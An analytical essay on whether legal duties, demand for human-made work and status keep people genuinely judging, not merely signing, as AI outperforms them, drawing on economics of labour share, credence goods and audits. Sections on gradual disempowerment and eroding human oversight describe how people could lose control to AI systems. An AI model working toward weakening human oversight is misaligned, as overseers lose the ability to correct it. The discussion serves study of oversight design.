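# Does demand for human judgment keep people thinking, or only signing? Law, markets and status as limits on deferral to AI

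## Full deferral and the three forces said to resist it

Deferral to AI means acting on an AI system's output in place of one's own judgment, and it comes in degrees. One doctor may read a scan, compare the software's reading and then decide, while a busier doctor may look only at the software's reading. In full deferral, a person or organisation adopts the AI's output every time, so their own judgment never changes the result. A hospital can employ a reviewer and still defer fully if the reviewer approves every output.

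As AI systems become faster, cheaper and more accurate than people, competition pushes towards full deferral. Three forces might push back. Some laws require a person to make a decision or to answer for it. Some buyers pay more for work done by a person. And people admire skill exercised without help, which gives skilled people a reason to keep using it. All three can keep a human somewhere in the process, but it is harder to establish whether they keep that human thinking.

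### Why competition favours deferral

People take time to think and have to be paid for it. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, without hints. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, got 49 final answers right at an average cost of under three dollars. A research group that insisted on doing such calculations by hand would publish later and pay more for each result.

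If AI were only faster and cheaper than people, there would still be a case for having someone check its work. That case weakens once the AI makes fewer errors than the checker. Suppose an AI gets 1 case in 100 wrong, and a reviewer checks all 100 and changes five answers. One change corrects the AI's only error, but the other four replace correct answers with wrong ones, so the review raises the number of errors from one to four.

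The example generalises to any task where each case has two possible answers. Every change the reviewer makes then either corrects an error or creates one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the changes are right. Suppose the AI errs in a share *e* of cases, the reviewer changes its answer in a share *o* (the override rate), and a share *p* of those changes are right. The error rate after review is *e* + *o*(1 − 2*p*). Right changes cannot outnumber the AI's mistakes, so a reviewer with an override rate above 2*e* increases errors even if they correct every mistake the AI made. For an AI that errs once in 100 cases, this limit is 2 changes in 100, and it falls as the AI improves.

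Something close to this happened when Chandra and colleagues marked the agent's answers. They first counted several correct answers as wrong because these differed from the experts' own solutions, in which the experts later found subtle errors. Had the experts been reviewers with a veto, they would have replaced good answers with bad ones. In a laboratory task on telling lies from truth, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants who saw the predictions of a 90%-accurate model reached 76% accuracy, whereas copying the predictions would have given them about 89%.

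The arithmetic counts all errors alike, but a reviewer who spoils four trivial answers and stops one fatal dose is worth having. It also assumes that the human contribution takes the form of a veto. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people an AI's advice with a scheme in which a person and the AI judge separately and another person settles any disagreement. Separate judging was more accurate overall, mostly because it let more correct AI answers through. When the AI was right, the tiebreakers sided with it in 71% of disagreements, whereas people who received correct advice took it up only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, separate judging did worse than advice by about 12 percentage points.

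There are also tasks at which the AI does not err less than people. Chandra and colleagues think physicists still have to choose which problems are worth solving, because AI agents asked for new problems dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. They say this is an impression they cannot quantify.

Philosophers have a version of the same argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out under the name AI preemptionism. If an authority reliably outperforms you, its verdict should replace your own reasons, since any half-measure, such as balancing its view against yours, risks lowering your accuracy. Lange rejects this. Users may assume from an AI's general success that it has already taken account of what they know, when it has not, and a doctor who drops their own reasoning for an opaque verdict has no understanding to fall back on. Lange would have people defer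 by default and hold back in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the AI's validated domain
- evidence points to bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees
- the user has information that the AI plausibly did not consider.

These are roughly the circumstances in which more than half of a reviewer's changes could be right. But someone has to keep watching for them, which takes up time that deferral would save. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, points out that checking a very accurate system can cost more than checking a mediocre one, because inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites a finding by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) concludes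 that police forces can have the promised automation only to the extent that they relax human oversight.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that long use of automation wears down the vigilance and domain knowledge that oversight needs. If they are right, an organisation that begins with light review may find years later that fewer of its reviewers' changes are correct, which would give its managers a better reason to end the review than they had at the start.

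### The biological part of a merged mind

Some people hope to avoid losing to machines by joining them, through implants or the gradual replacement of parts of the brain. Nobody has built such a mind, so this is speculation, but the argument from competition applies with little change. If each decision takes one second of biological thought and one second of machine computation, making the machine part a thousand times faster only cuts the total from 2 seconds to 1.001, about half. A rival that skips the biological step decides in a thousandth of a second.

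Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also concludes that matching the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably mean dispensing with the biological core altogether in the long run. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, extends the argument to minds that already run on computers. In this scenario, competitive minds outsource arithmetic to specialised modules, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Minds that prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, enjoy the work but are less efficient and lose out over time.

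Bostrom distinguishes two ways the hobbyists could lose out. They might run out of resources and die off, or they might carry on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing. Human judgment could likewise survive as a pastime with almost no effect on what happens.

Bostrom presents this as a possibility that should shake confidence in progress, not as a forecast. But biological judgment would last in a merged mind if it still did some job better than any faster component, or if somebody with resources valued its involvement for its own sake.

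### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to whole societies and contrasts its scenario with the sudden AI takeover described in much writing on AI safety. On its account, people influence the economy, culture and the state partly through explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to function. As machine alternatives become more competitive, that need falls and the explicit controls weaken too. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up. Influence lost in the economy then makes influence in politics and culture harder to hold, though people might remain nominally sovereign throughout.

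The paper includes legal requirements for human oversight among its possible remedies, alongside subsidies and cultural norms that favour human involvement. It treats most such measures as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade the letter or the spirit of the rules would remain. It says much less about preferences for human work. It mentions both consumers who buy according to their values and niche markets for human creators, but does not examine whether a lasting premium on human-made work could keep people economically necessary. This is a gap in the argument, since such a premium would change which firms are competitive.

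Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the broader complaint that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the loss of influence and none that slows it, so that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. The criticism goes a bit far, since Kulveit and colleagues discuss countermeasures and expect them to fail, but it does identify where the dispute lies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sympathetic critique, accepts that people could lose power without any AI seeking it, but holds that this would still depend on AI systems being misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from those of the people they serve.

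*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, treats deference to AI as distinct from disempowerment and not inherently a problem. It raises the concern that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' output drifts from human values. Human judgment that still affected results would be one way to notice this drift.

### Legal duty, buyers' preference and status

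The three forces act at different points. A legal duty changes the incentive to defer. If every competitor in a market must have a person decide, none loses business to the others by complying. This directly answers the argument from competition, at least where the law applies and regulators can detect evasion.

Buyers who prefer human work can keep a slower and more expensive worker in business by paying the difference. Some economists expect spending on human services to grow as machines make other things cheap. No regulator has to enforce this preference, but buyers need some way to tell what they have bought.

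Status may motivate individuals to keep up a skill that others admire. Bostrom considers whether such display could protect activities that competition would otherwise remove, as the peacock's tail survives because only a fit bird can sustain one. He is doubtful, partly because easier ways to prove the same qualities may emerge. Professional lenders, for example, already look at bank statements rather than expensive watches. By the same reasoning, an employer who wants to know whether someone can think without help could test them once and never again.

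### Genuine and nominal participation

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) objects that writers use the phrase "human in the loop" to suggest safety, much as companies use green language to suggest care for the environment. In this report, participation is genuine when a person forms a judgment that could have changed the outcome, with the time, information and authority to do so. It is nominal when the process includes the person's name, presence or signature but their judgment makes no difference to the outcome.

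Human judgment is more than nominal if a different judgment of the same case would have changed the outcome. When a loan officer approves a refusal that an AI has drafted, the test is whether the applicant would have got the loan if the officer had concluded that they were able to repay it. If the software would have sent the refusal anyway, or a manager would have reinstated it, the officer's part was nominal. It was also nominal if the officer had eight seconds per file and never formed a view, because then there is no judgment to vary. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), drawing on a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, likewise argues that a compulsory approval step provides no oversight when people complete it as a matter of routine.

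An officer can participate genuinely without ever disagreeing with the AI. One who studies 300 files and agrees with the AI on each has the same override rate, zero, as a colleague who approves them all without studying them. A high rate shows only that reviewers changed outcomes, possibly for the worse. An employer would learn more from either of two proposed checks than from counting overrides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the agreements for rubber-stamping. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes checking whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently, and whether they could actually change outcomes.

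A harder case is the officer who does think, but only about a summary the AI wrote. The officer could have changed the result by reaching a different conclusion, but had little chance of reaching one. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how a person can stay responsible for a final decision while the system shapes the judgment behind it. This can happen even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Genuine participation is therefore partly a matter of degree, and depends on how much the person knows from sources other than the AI.

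People who insist on a human may want judgment, presence, or someone to hold responsible. A nurse who sits with a dying patient provides valuable presence whether or not the nurse decides anything. Someone held responsible can be sued, dismissed or forgiven. Only the demand for judgment requires the human to think. Sign-off is a person's formal approval of a decision, for which that person or their employer then answers. It can satisfy the demand for responsibility even if the signer has not read the file.

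Penalizing people for mistakes can lead them to use their judgment, because it gives them a reason to look for mistakes. But this works only where looking reduces mistakes. If the reviewer who turned one error into four were penalized for each error, the safest course would be to stop making changes and sign.

The evidence on each force therefore has to show whether the regulator, the buyer or the admirer would notice if the person stopped thinking but went on signing, selling the work or taking the credit, and whether the reward would stop.

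## Economic models of how much human work people will want

Kulveit and colleagues left open whether buyers who prefer human work could keep people economically necessary. Two economists took up the question and then debated it in public. Alex Imas expects such work to remain a substantial part of rich economies (*What will be scarce?*, 2026), while Philip Trammell expects its share to dwindle (*Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, 2026).

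Much of the argument concerns the labour share, the part of total income that people earn by working. In standard models of automation, it falls towards zero once machines can do everything people can. Trammell explains this by noting that the world's non-Italians collectively earn more than its Italians because there are so many more of them. Machines that matched people's abilities and outnumbered them would likewise earn more for their owners than people earned by working. Wages could still rise in absolute terms, but most of the economy would no longer depend on anyone's work.

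This reasoning assumes that machines can supply everything buyers want. They cannot supply what Trammell calls human-intrinsic goods, which by definition only a person can provide. For example, a robot cannot give a concert by human performers, however well it plays.

### Rising incomes and the relational sector

Imas starts with the example of Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to mechanise, and the company spent several years automating its shops and cutting staff to improve thin margins. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay. The case supports Imas only in part, because seats and ceramic cups are not labour, but Starbucks did reverse a kind of automation that already worked.

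The general argument is that automation makes commodities cheaper, meaning products whose value has nothing to do with who made them. People then spend the money they save on goods and services whose value includes the person providing them. Imas calls this the relational sector: teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality, live performance and craft. The precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. There is a limit to how much people can eat, so they spent their growing incomes on other things, and workers moved into producing those.

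How far spending shifts depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which spending on a good rises when income rises by 1% and prices stay the same. A good with an elasticity above 1, which economists call a luxury, takes up a larger share of the budget as people get richer. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) estimates elasticities for American households and for 39 countries since the Second World War. The estimates for the average American household are 0.37 for agricultural goods, 0.83 for manufactured goods and 1.20 for services. If that household's budget grows by 10%, its spending on farm products rises by less than 4% and its spending on services by about 12%.

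Imas also relies on a result from Comin and colleagues about why services grow. Economists often explain this growth by Baumol's cost disease: services stay labour-intensive while other things get cheaper, so they absorb more of the budget. That explanation would no longer apply if AI made services cheap too, but growth caused by rising incomes could continue because it depends on what richer people want. Comin and colleagues separated the effects of prices and income on the movement of workers between sectors within countries. For services relative to manufacturing, price changes alone accounted for 27% of the movement their model predicted, and they attribute the other 73% to income. Imas gives the income effect as over 75%.

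But "services" is a much wider category than work in which the person matters. It includes banking and telecommunications, where customers have mostly been glad to deal with machines. Sen, in *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level*, separates services with fast productivity growth from the rest because lumping them together distorts the estimates. Comin and colleagues also found widely differing elasticities when they divided services more finely. Even for services as a whole, they estimated an elasticity of 1.29 for Tanzania in 2000 and only 1.04 for the Netherlands. Elasticities weighted by spending have to average 1, so a sector that already takes most of the budget cannot stay far above that. Imas's argument therefore depends on the relational part of services having a high elasticity of its own, which these estimates do not establish.

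*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) comes closer to measuring human work. Hubmer calculated how much labour was used across all stages of producing each of several hundred types of American goods and services, and matched the results to household spending records. Richer households spent a larger part of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Growth should therefore raise labour's share of income, and until the early 1980s this effect offset the replacement of workers by cheaper machines. Then the yearly fall in equipment prices relative to consumer prices increased from about 3% to about 6%, and labour's share declined.

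Both studies cover decades in which people who bought a service usually got a human worker because no machine could do the job. A rich family that employs a nanny may want a person, or may only want the children looked after. Imas recognises that a sector can resist automation because the work is technically difficult to automate or because people prefer human workers, but spending data from this period cannot separate the two reasons. The same limit applies to Imas's figures from the 2022 US consumer survey, in which the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, with a much larger ratio for dining out, entertainment and education.

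Imas expects the preference itself to grow, since people want things partly because others cannot have them. In experiments by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for an identical product when they learned that a random part of the group would be excluded from getting it. Participants were anonymous, so they were not showing off. General prosperity does not satisfy this desire, because it depends on having what others lack. Human work suits the desire well if buyers regard anything AI touches as endlessly reproducible, and an experiment with art prints by Imas and Graelin Mandel suggests that they do. But other scarce goods, such as beach houses, can also satisfy it.

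Imas argues that in rich countries, spending and jobs will move into the relational sector, and that demand there will keep the labour share well above zero. This is not a prediction that the share will rise or even hold steady. Imas is more worried about poor countries, whose economies grew by making commodities for the rich.

### A model in which people spend nearly everything on human work

Trammell is sceptical of the conclusion but begins by showing how it could come out even stronger than Imas claims. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

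u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L is the quantity of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work at most 1. Nobody in this model needs human work to live well, and nobody is especially fond of it. The difference is that K can grow without limit, whereas there is never more than one worker per person.

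Buyers shift their money around until the last dollar spent on each good brings the same satisfaction. Prices therefore settle in proportion to the value of one more unit, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−L for human work. Multiplying each by its quantity gives labour's share of spending:

labour share = Le^−L ÷ (Le^−L + 10Ke^−K)

With L = 1, the share is about 9% at K = 1, 52% at K = 5 and 99% at K = 10. At K = 10, machine-made goods are so plentiful that one more is worth almost nothing, and total spending on them has collapsed even though people have ten times as many as at K = 1.

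Human work's 99% share of spending reflects its scarcity more than its importance. At K = 10, it supplies about 6% of the satisfaction in the model, and it absorbs nearly all spending only because people already have as much as they want of everything else. An economy could therefore spend almost all of its income on human work that had little effect on how it ran.

Human work is also a luxury in this model, which matches Hubmer's finding that labour-intensive goods are luxuries in practice. In Trammell's example, K = 5, L = 1 and the average budget is 1. Someone with a budget below 0.38 buys no human work, while someone with a very large budget spends about five-sixths of it on human work.

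### What happens when new goods keep appearing

Trammell doubts the model mainly because it holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have written the same formula with songs in place of human work, and argued that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would eventually spend everything on singers. After a thousand years of growth, people spend almost nothing on singers, because they invented new goods such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

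To include invention, Trammell replaces the fixed ceiling of 10 with a number N that rises as new goods appear, and writes the machine term as N(1 − e^−K/N). If N grows in step with K, one more machine-made good is worth e^−1 however many there are. With L = 1, labour's share is then 1 ÷ (1 + K), which is about 9% at K = 10 and 1% at K = 100. The result changes if invention is slower, for example if N grows only with the square root of K.

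| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Labour share, ceiling fixed at 10 | Labour share, N = K | Labour share, N = √K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% | 99% |

In the very long run, labour's share falls in this model only if the range of goods grows almost in proportion to their quantity. That condition is demanding, but Trammell thinks it is plausible because AI would invent goods as well as manufacture them. The history of single products gives this some support. The original Coca-Cola had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and has under a fifth today, as rivals kept inventing other drinks, although the company could produce whatever quantity was most profitable.

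New goods need not be bad for workers. Struck and Velic (2019), in *Automation, New Technology and Non-Homothetic Preferences*, model demand as shifting towards increasingly sophisticated goods to explain why labour kept a substantial share of income through centuries of automation. Trammell argues that labour kept its share because people could do things no machine could. Once machines can do those things, the only reason to buy from a person is that they are human. Trammell allows that this may be reason enough in football, but points out that a product's identity has rarely protected it from new competitors.

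### Scarce time and other routes to status

Enjoying human work usually takes time, which the buyer could spend on something else. Trammell changes the formula to show the effect:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

Here L is the fraction of a person's time spent with the human-provided good, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. Time spent on one is unavailable for the other. Once N(1 − e^−K) is greater than 1, it is best to spend no time with the human-provided good, even if it is free. People who prefer a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even at no charge. Appetite is limited in the same way, since a meal cooked by a person replaces a machine-made one that might be healthier and taste better.

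Trammell mentions a partial exception, which is that an audience can take in years of a musician's writing and practice during one song. The same applies to much intellectual work. A judge's ruling or an editor's corrections may take an hour to read, however long the judge or editor thought about them, so the time argument barely applies. But the reader sees almost none of that thinking and would struggle to tell whether a person had done any.

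Status is another reason to buy human work. Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue in *A world without work?* that new technology need not reduce the demand for labour as long as people care about their social standing. If machines make every possession cheap, possessions no longer set anyone apart, but another person's time is still limited.

Trammell objects that many other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and products under patent. Mining alone makes up 1.2% of the US economy, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6%. Trammell's second objection is that people can seek status by owning capital. Rich people already accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses and famous restaurants, and some compete simply to be richest. People who compete by investing keep their wealth, unlike those who spend it on servants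 and performers, so over time the investors' tastes count for more in the market. Once machines can build machines, two people racing to own the most capital could in principle push labour's share of income to zero.

The second objection is stronger because it does not depend on guessing which scarce goods people will like. But it assumes that investors keep investing for generations and that no tax or inheritance breaks up their fortunes. Trammell calls the essay a collection of arguments of varying rigour and concludes that demand for human-intrinsic goods will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it.

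### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Imas's essay already contains a reply to Trammell. Trammell asks what happens to labour's total share of income in the limit, as capital accumulates and new products multiply, while Imas asks which sectors gain spending and jobs in rich countries as commodities become cheap. Both answers could be right, since Hubmer found that rising incomes shifted demand towards labour-intensive goods even while labour's total share fell. Imas also points to today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and eat hand-prepared food although machines could supply substitutes.

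Trammell replied in the comments that if this is the difference, then the question about the total share is the one that matters for labour's future. The formal model behind Imas's essay leaves out new products, which could undo the shift it predicts. The rich have bought more human work than the poor since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet they still spend close to nothing on human performers. A medieval lord's budget would have been a poor guide to how an American on $40,000 spends money now, and a billionaire's may be a poor guide to future spending for the same reason.

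Imas objected that medieval lords could not choose between handmade goods and automated substitutes, whereas billionaires can and still choose people. Imas also thought performers were the wrong thing to count, because the relational sector includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which already make up a large part of the economy. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, their relational share may have risen a lot and might keep rising. Imas admitted that the essay had overstated the difference between their questions. They still disagree about how much of the service economy to count and whether demand for it will outweigh the pull of new products.

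Trammell's argument about billionaires is stronger than Imas's. Billionaires' purchases show what they prefer among existing products, but Trammell's point is about products that do not exist yet. Imas has a fair complaint about the size of the sector, because a model built around concerts leaves out most of the jobs at issue. But a school's entire wage bill cannot count as evidence that parents want a human teacher, because until recently they had no alternative.

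### Jobs that machines could already do

Jobs that a machine can already do are more informative, because a buyer who still pays a person presumably wants a human to do the work. The economist Adam Ozimek collects such cases in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, published in February 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a US research group. The player piano dates from 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. Recorded music is almost free, but over 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

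One reader pointed out that since 1900 the US population has grown more than four and a half times and the number of musicians only two and a half times, so there are roughly half as many musicians per person. The profession has survived but shrunk as a share of the population, much as Bostrom imagined for minds that go on doing things for themselves.

Ozimek's other main example is waiters. Tablets that let diners order and pay reached 125 branches of the restaurant chain Chili's in 2013, and thousands of restaurants now have them. The United States still has 1.9 million waiters, and official forecasters expect the number to fall by only 1% over a decade. Ozimek describes the job as fully automated on paper, which overstates what a tablet does, since somebody still has to carry the plates. The most expensive restaurants are the least likely to use tablets and employ the most people to serve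 each table, which is better evidence that diners want human service.

Ozimek infers that the human touch is a normal good, meaning that people want more of it as their incomes rise, but admits that empirical evidence is scarce. Imas needs a stronger property. A normal good has an income elasticity above zero, but a good's share of spending rises with income only if its elasticity is above 1. If incomes double and spending on live music rises by half, live music is a normal good, but its share of spending has fallen by a quarter.

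Ozimek argues that some demand for human workers will remain, and that governments can build on it by redistributing income and subsidising wages. He does not claim that a preference for human work always protects jobs. Cinema musicians lost theirs when films acquired sound, and machines make most furniture, although craft fairs still sell handmade pieces. Imas's account also needs something like redistribution, as several readers of that essay noticed. If the gains from AI go mainly to a few owners, most people will not have the extra money to spend on human services, and the owners have limited time to be taught, fed and entertained.

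### Paying for a person and paying for their thinking

In Trammell's formula, L is an amount of human work, and a buyer gets the same satisfaction from it whether the worker weighs each decision or follows instructions from a screen. Imas more specifically lists judgment, attention, memory, warmth and presence as things that can make a person part of a product's value. A handwritten note on a coffee cup may show attention and warmth but involves very little judgment.

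Imas's reply to Trammell implies that more jobs could offer warmth without judgment. In Imas's account, automation removes the non-relational parts of service jobs, so customers pay mainly for the relational part. Suppose an AI makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, while a doctor explains both and comforts the patient. Patients might like their appointments better, the clinic might hire more doctors, and labour's share of income could rise. But a doctor who passes on the AI's choice every time has deferred to it fully.

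A designer of customer-service AI at the software company Salesforce described a similar division of work in a comment on Imas's essay. The designer wrote that in the companies that get the most out of the product, the software looks up the case, retrieves the policy and plans the solution, leaving the human representative free to ask a real question and acknowledge the customer's frustration. The commenter offered this as an example of the relational sector taking shape, and in it the software does the reasoning while the person supplies the sympathy. This is one vendor's employee describing successful clients, so it doesn't show how common the arrangement is.

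Neither model has a term for judgment, so neither can predict whether buyers would pay less for a person who had stopped using their own judgment. For some products they presumably would. Trammell notes that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, and a player who secretly took moves from a computer would be cheating that audience. But a patient who wanted reassurance might not object to a doctor who secretly took advice from a computer.

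## Models of when demand rewards real participation and when a substitute will do

A patient who objected to a doctor secretly using a computer would have trouble finding out about it. The diagnosis reads the same whether the doctor worked it out or copied it, and a correct one helps the patient just as much. People who pay for human thinking, and regulators who require it, usually see only the result.

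Economists call something a credence good if it has a quality that the buyer cannot check even after using it. Shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and they learn whether a wine is good by drinking it, but they may never learn whether their car needed the part a garage replaced. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term. According to *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), the original paper was about unnecessary services, where the customer can tell that a repair worked but not whether a smaller one would have worked too. This ignorance seems to matter in practice. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

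Human thinking is a credence good in the wider sense that the buyer knows what they want but may never find out whether they got it. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter trace this sense to the same 1973 paper. In a blind test across eight countries, cited in *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), 97% of listeners could not tell AI music from human music. Even listeners who knew a person was involved would not know how much of the composing that person had done.

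### How fakes drive out genuine work

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that trade can fail entirely when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In the model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Lowering the price drives away the better cars that remain, and the average car is still worth only three-quarters of its price to buyers, so no cars are sold at any price.

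Akerlof applied the same reasoning to dishonesty. Sellers who pass off bad goods as good cheat their customers and also drive honest sellers out of business.

Suppose buyers would pay $20 extra for work they know a person made, and such work costs $12 extra to make. If buyers cannot tell it from an AI's work but know what share of the market is human-made, they will pay a premium of $20 times that share.

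| Share of work that is genuine | Extra price buyers pay | Honest maker's extra profit | Faker's extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20 | $8 | $20 |
| 80% | $16 | $4 | $16 |
| 60% | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| 40% | $8 | −$4 | $8 |

Honest makers lose money once the genuine share falls below 60%. As they leave, the share falls further and the extra price shrinks towards zero, even though buyers would still pay $20 for the real thing. Fakers earn $12 more than honest makers at every share, so price alone never rewards honesty. Conscience or fear of exposure may keep some makers honest, but only while the share is above 60%.

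The threshold is the extra cost of human work divided by the extra amount buyers would pay for it. If cheaper AI raised the extra cost from $12 to $18, honest makers would start to leave when the genuine share fell below 90%. Fakers may also have a better product. The model in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) allows AI-generated content to cost less than human content and still attract more viewers.

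The problem would remain even if buyers trusted every label. They would still offer $20, but a faker could charge $11 extra and undercut every honest maker.

Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences as institutions that protect buyers. They protect people who pay for someone's thinking less well than people who buy cars. A brand name gives a seller a reason to maintain quality because disappointed customers stop buying, but customers won't leave over a substitution they never discover. A guarantee offers little protection if nobody can show that the seller broke it. A licence shows that a doctor was once able to make a diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether the doctor made a particular diagnosis. Certifiers of human-made work try to fill this gap by checking how the work was made.

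Imitations are less likely to replace genuine work when they are expensive. *AI and the Market for Signals* models a market in which workers can pass off AI output as their own and firms cannot tell the two apart. The most able workers work harder than before to stay ahead of people who buy part of what they submit. This result does not hold when AI is very cheap, and AI is getting cheaper.

### What it costs to make someone read before signing

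A regulator who wants people to think before signing faces a similar problem. Suppose reading a file takes $10 worth of a reviewer's time and signing it unread takes $0.10 worth, so skipping the reading saves $9.90. If auditors examine 1 case in 1,000 and always detect an unread file, the penalty for each one caught must exceed $9,900 to make reading the less expensive choice, because a reviewer who signs 1,000 files unread saves $9,900 and can expect to be caught once.

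Real auditors would make mistakes. If they detected half of the unread files and wrongly accused a tenth of the careful readers, reading would lower the chance of a penalty in an audited case by only 40 percentage points. The penalty would then have to exceed $24,750.

Few reviewers could pay that, but more frequent audits would allow a smaller penalty. With a maximum penalty of $500 and auditors who make no mistakes, checking 1 case in 50 would be enough. If an audit cost $10, the same as reading the file, this would add only 20 cents per case.

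The harder problem is finding evidence that someone read the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. Written reasons are weak evidence if an AI can supply them for a few cents. A judgment recorded in advance is stronger evidence, although a reviewer could get that from another AI.

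Auditors could also plant errors and see who finds them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tried this on an AI reviewer that could make up to nine lookups to check a draft. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. In 120 further reviews, the experimenters told the reviewer the true error rate. It made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of these reviews, and switched from none to nine at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

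This result shows how someone who weighed only costs and benefits could stop checking altogether once drafts became good enough. Planting enough errors in the drafts might keep such a reviewer checking after the AI's own mistakes had become rare. The reviewer here was a language model following the arithmetic in its instructions, so the result is not evidence of how people behave.

### Penalties for not thinking and liability for bad outcomes

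The penalty in the audit example applies whether or not the decision was right, whereas under liability for outcomes the signer pays only if the decision turns out badly.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate the difference with a garage. If the customer pays only when the car runs but cannot see the repair, a dishonest mechanic will do a cheap repair and bill for an expensive one. If the customer asks to see the replaced parts, the mechanic cannot charge for work he never did, but may do expensive work that the car did not need. Likewise, a client protected only by liability for outcomes can get correct decisions and still pay for careful reading that never took place, while a client who can verify the reading gets it even when it adds nothing.

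In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either protection can be enough to keep experts honest if customers are alike and have good reason to stay with the expert who made the diagnosis. Chiu and Karni let customers differ in how burdensome they find a second opinion, and found that some fraud always remains. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also set aside cases in which nobody can see how much effort went into the diagnosis, such as when a reviewer may not have read the file.

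Suppose a reviewer must pay $5,000 for every wrong decision they sign, and that reading a file costs them $9.90 more than signing it unread. Reading lets them correct half of the AI's errors without adding new ones. If the AI errs once in 100 cases, reading saves an expected $25 per file, so the reviewer is better off reading. At one error in 1,000 cases, the expected saving falls to $2.50, and the reviewer is better off signing without reading.

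A regulator could restore the incentive to read by raising the charge to $20,000. But no charge would make reading profitable for a reviewer who, like the one in the earlier example, increased the number of errors from one to four.

The right penalty depends on why the law wants a person involved. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, recalls Robert Cooter's distinction between prices, which make people bear the harm they cause, and sanctions, which are meant to stop an act altogether. Liability for wrong decisions is a price, and firms can respond by getting accurate decisions from the cheapest source. A penalty for signing without reading is a sanction, so a lawmaker who imposes it must want reviewers to read even when reading doesn't change the decision, perhaps to keep them in practice or because applicants are owed a person's attention.

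Liability for negligence depends on conduct as well as harm, but it may not keep people thinking as AI improves. *Restatement* rules, which summarise American common law, make a principal liable for harm caused by negligent supervision of an agent, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a comparable rule for firms that supervise AI. Under one definition reported in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), however, conduct is negligent only if the foreseeable risk outweighs the expected benefit. As AI makes fewer errors, the risk of signing its work unread falls and may no longer outweigh the time saved.

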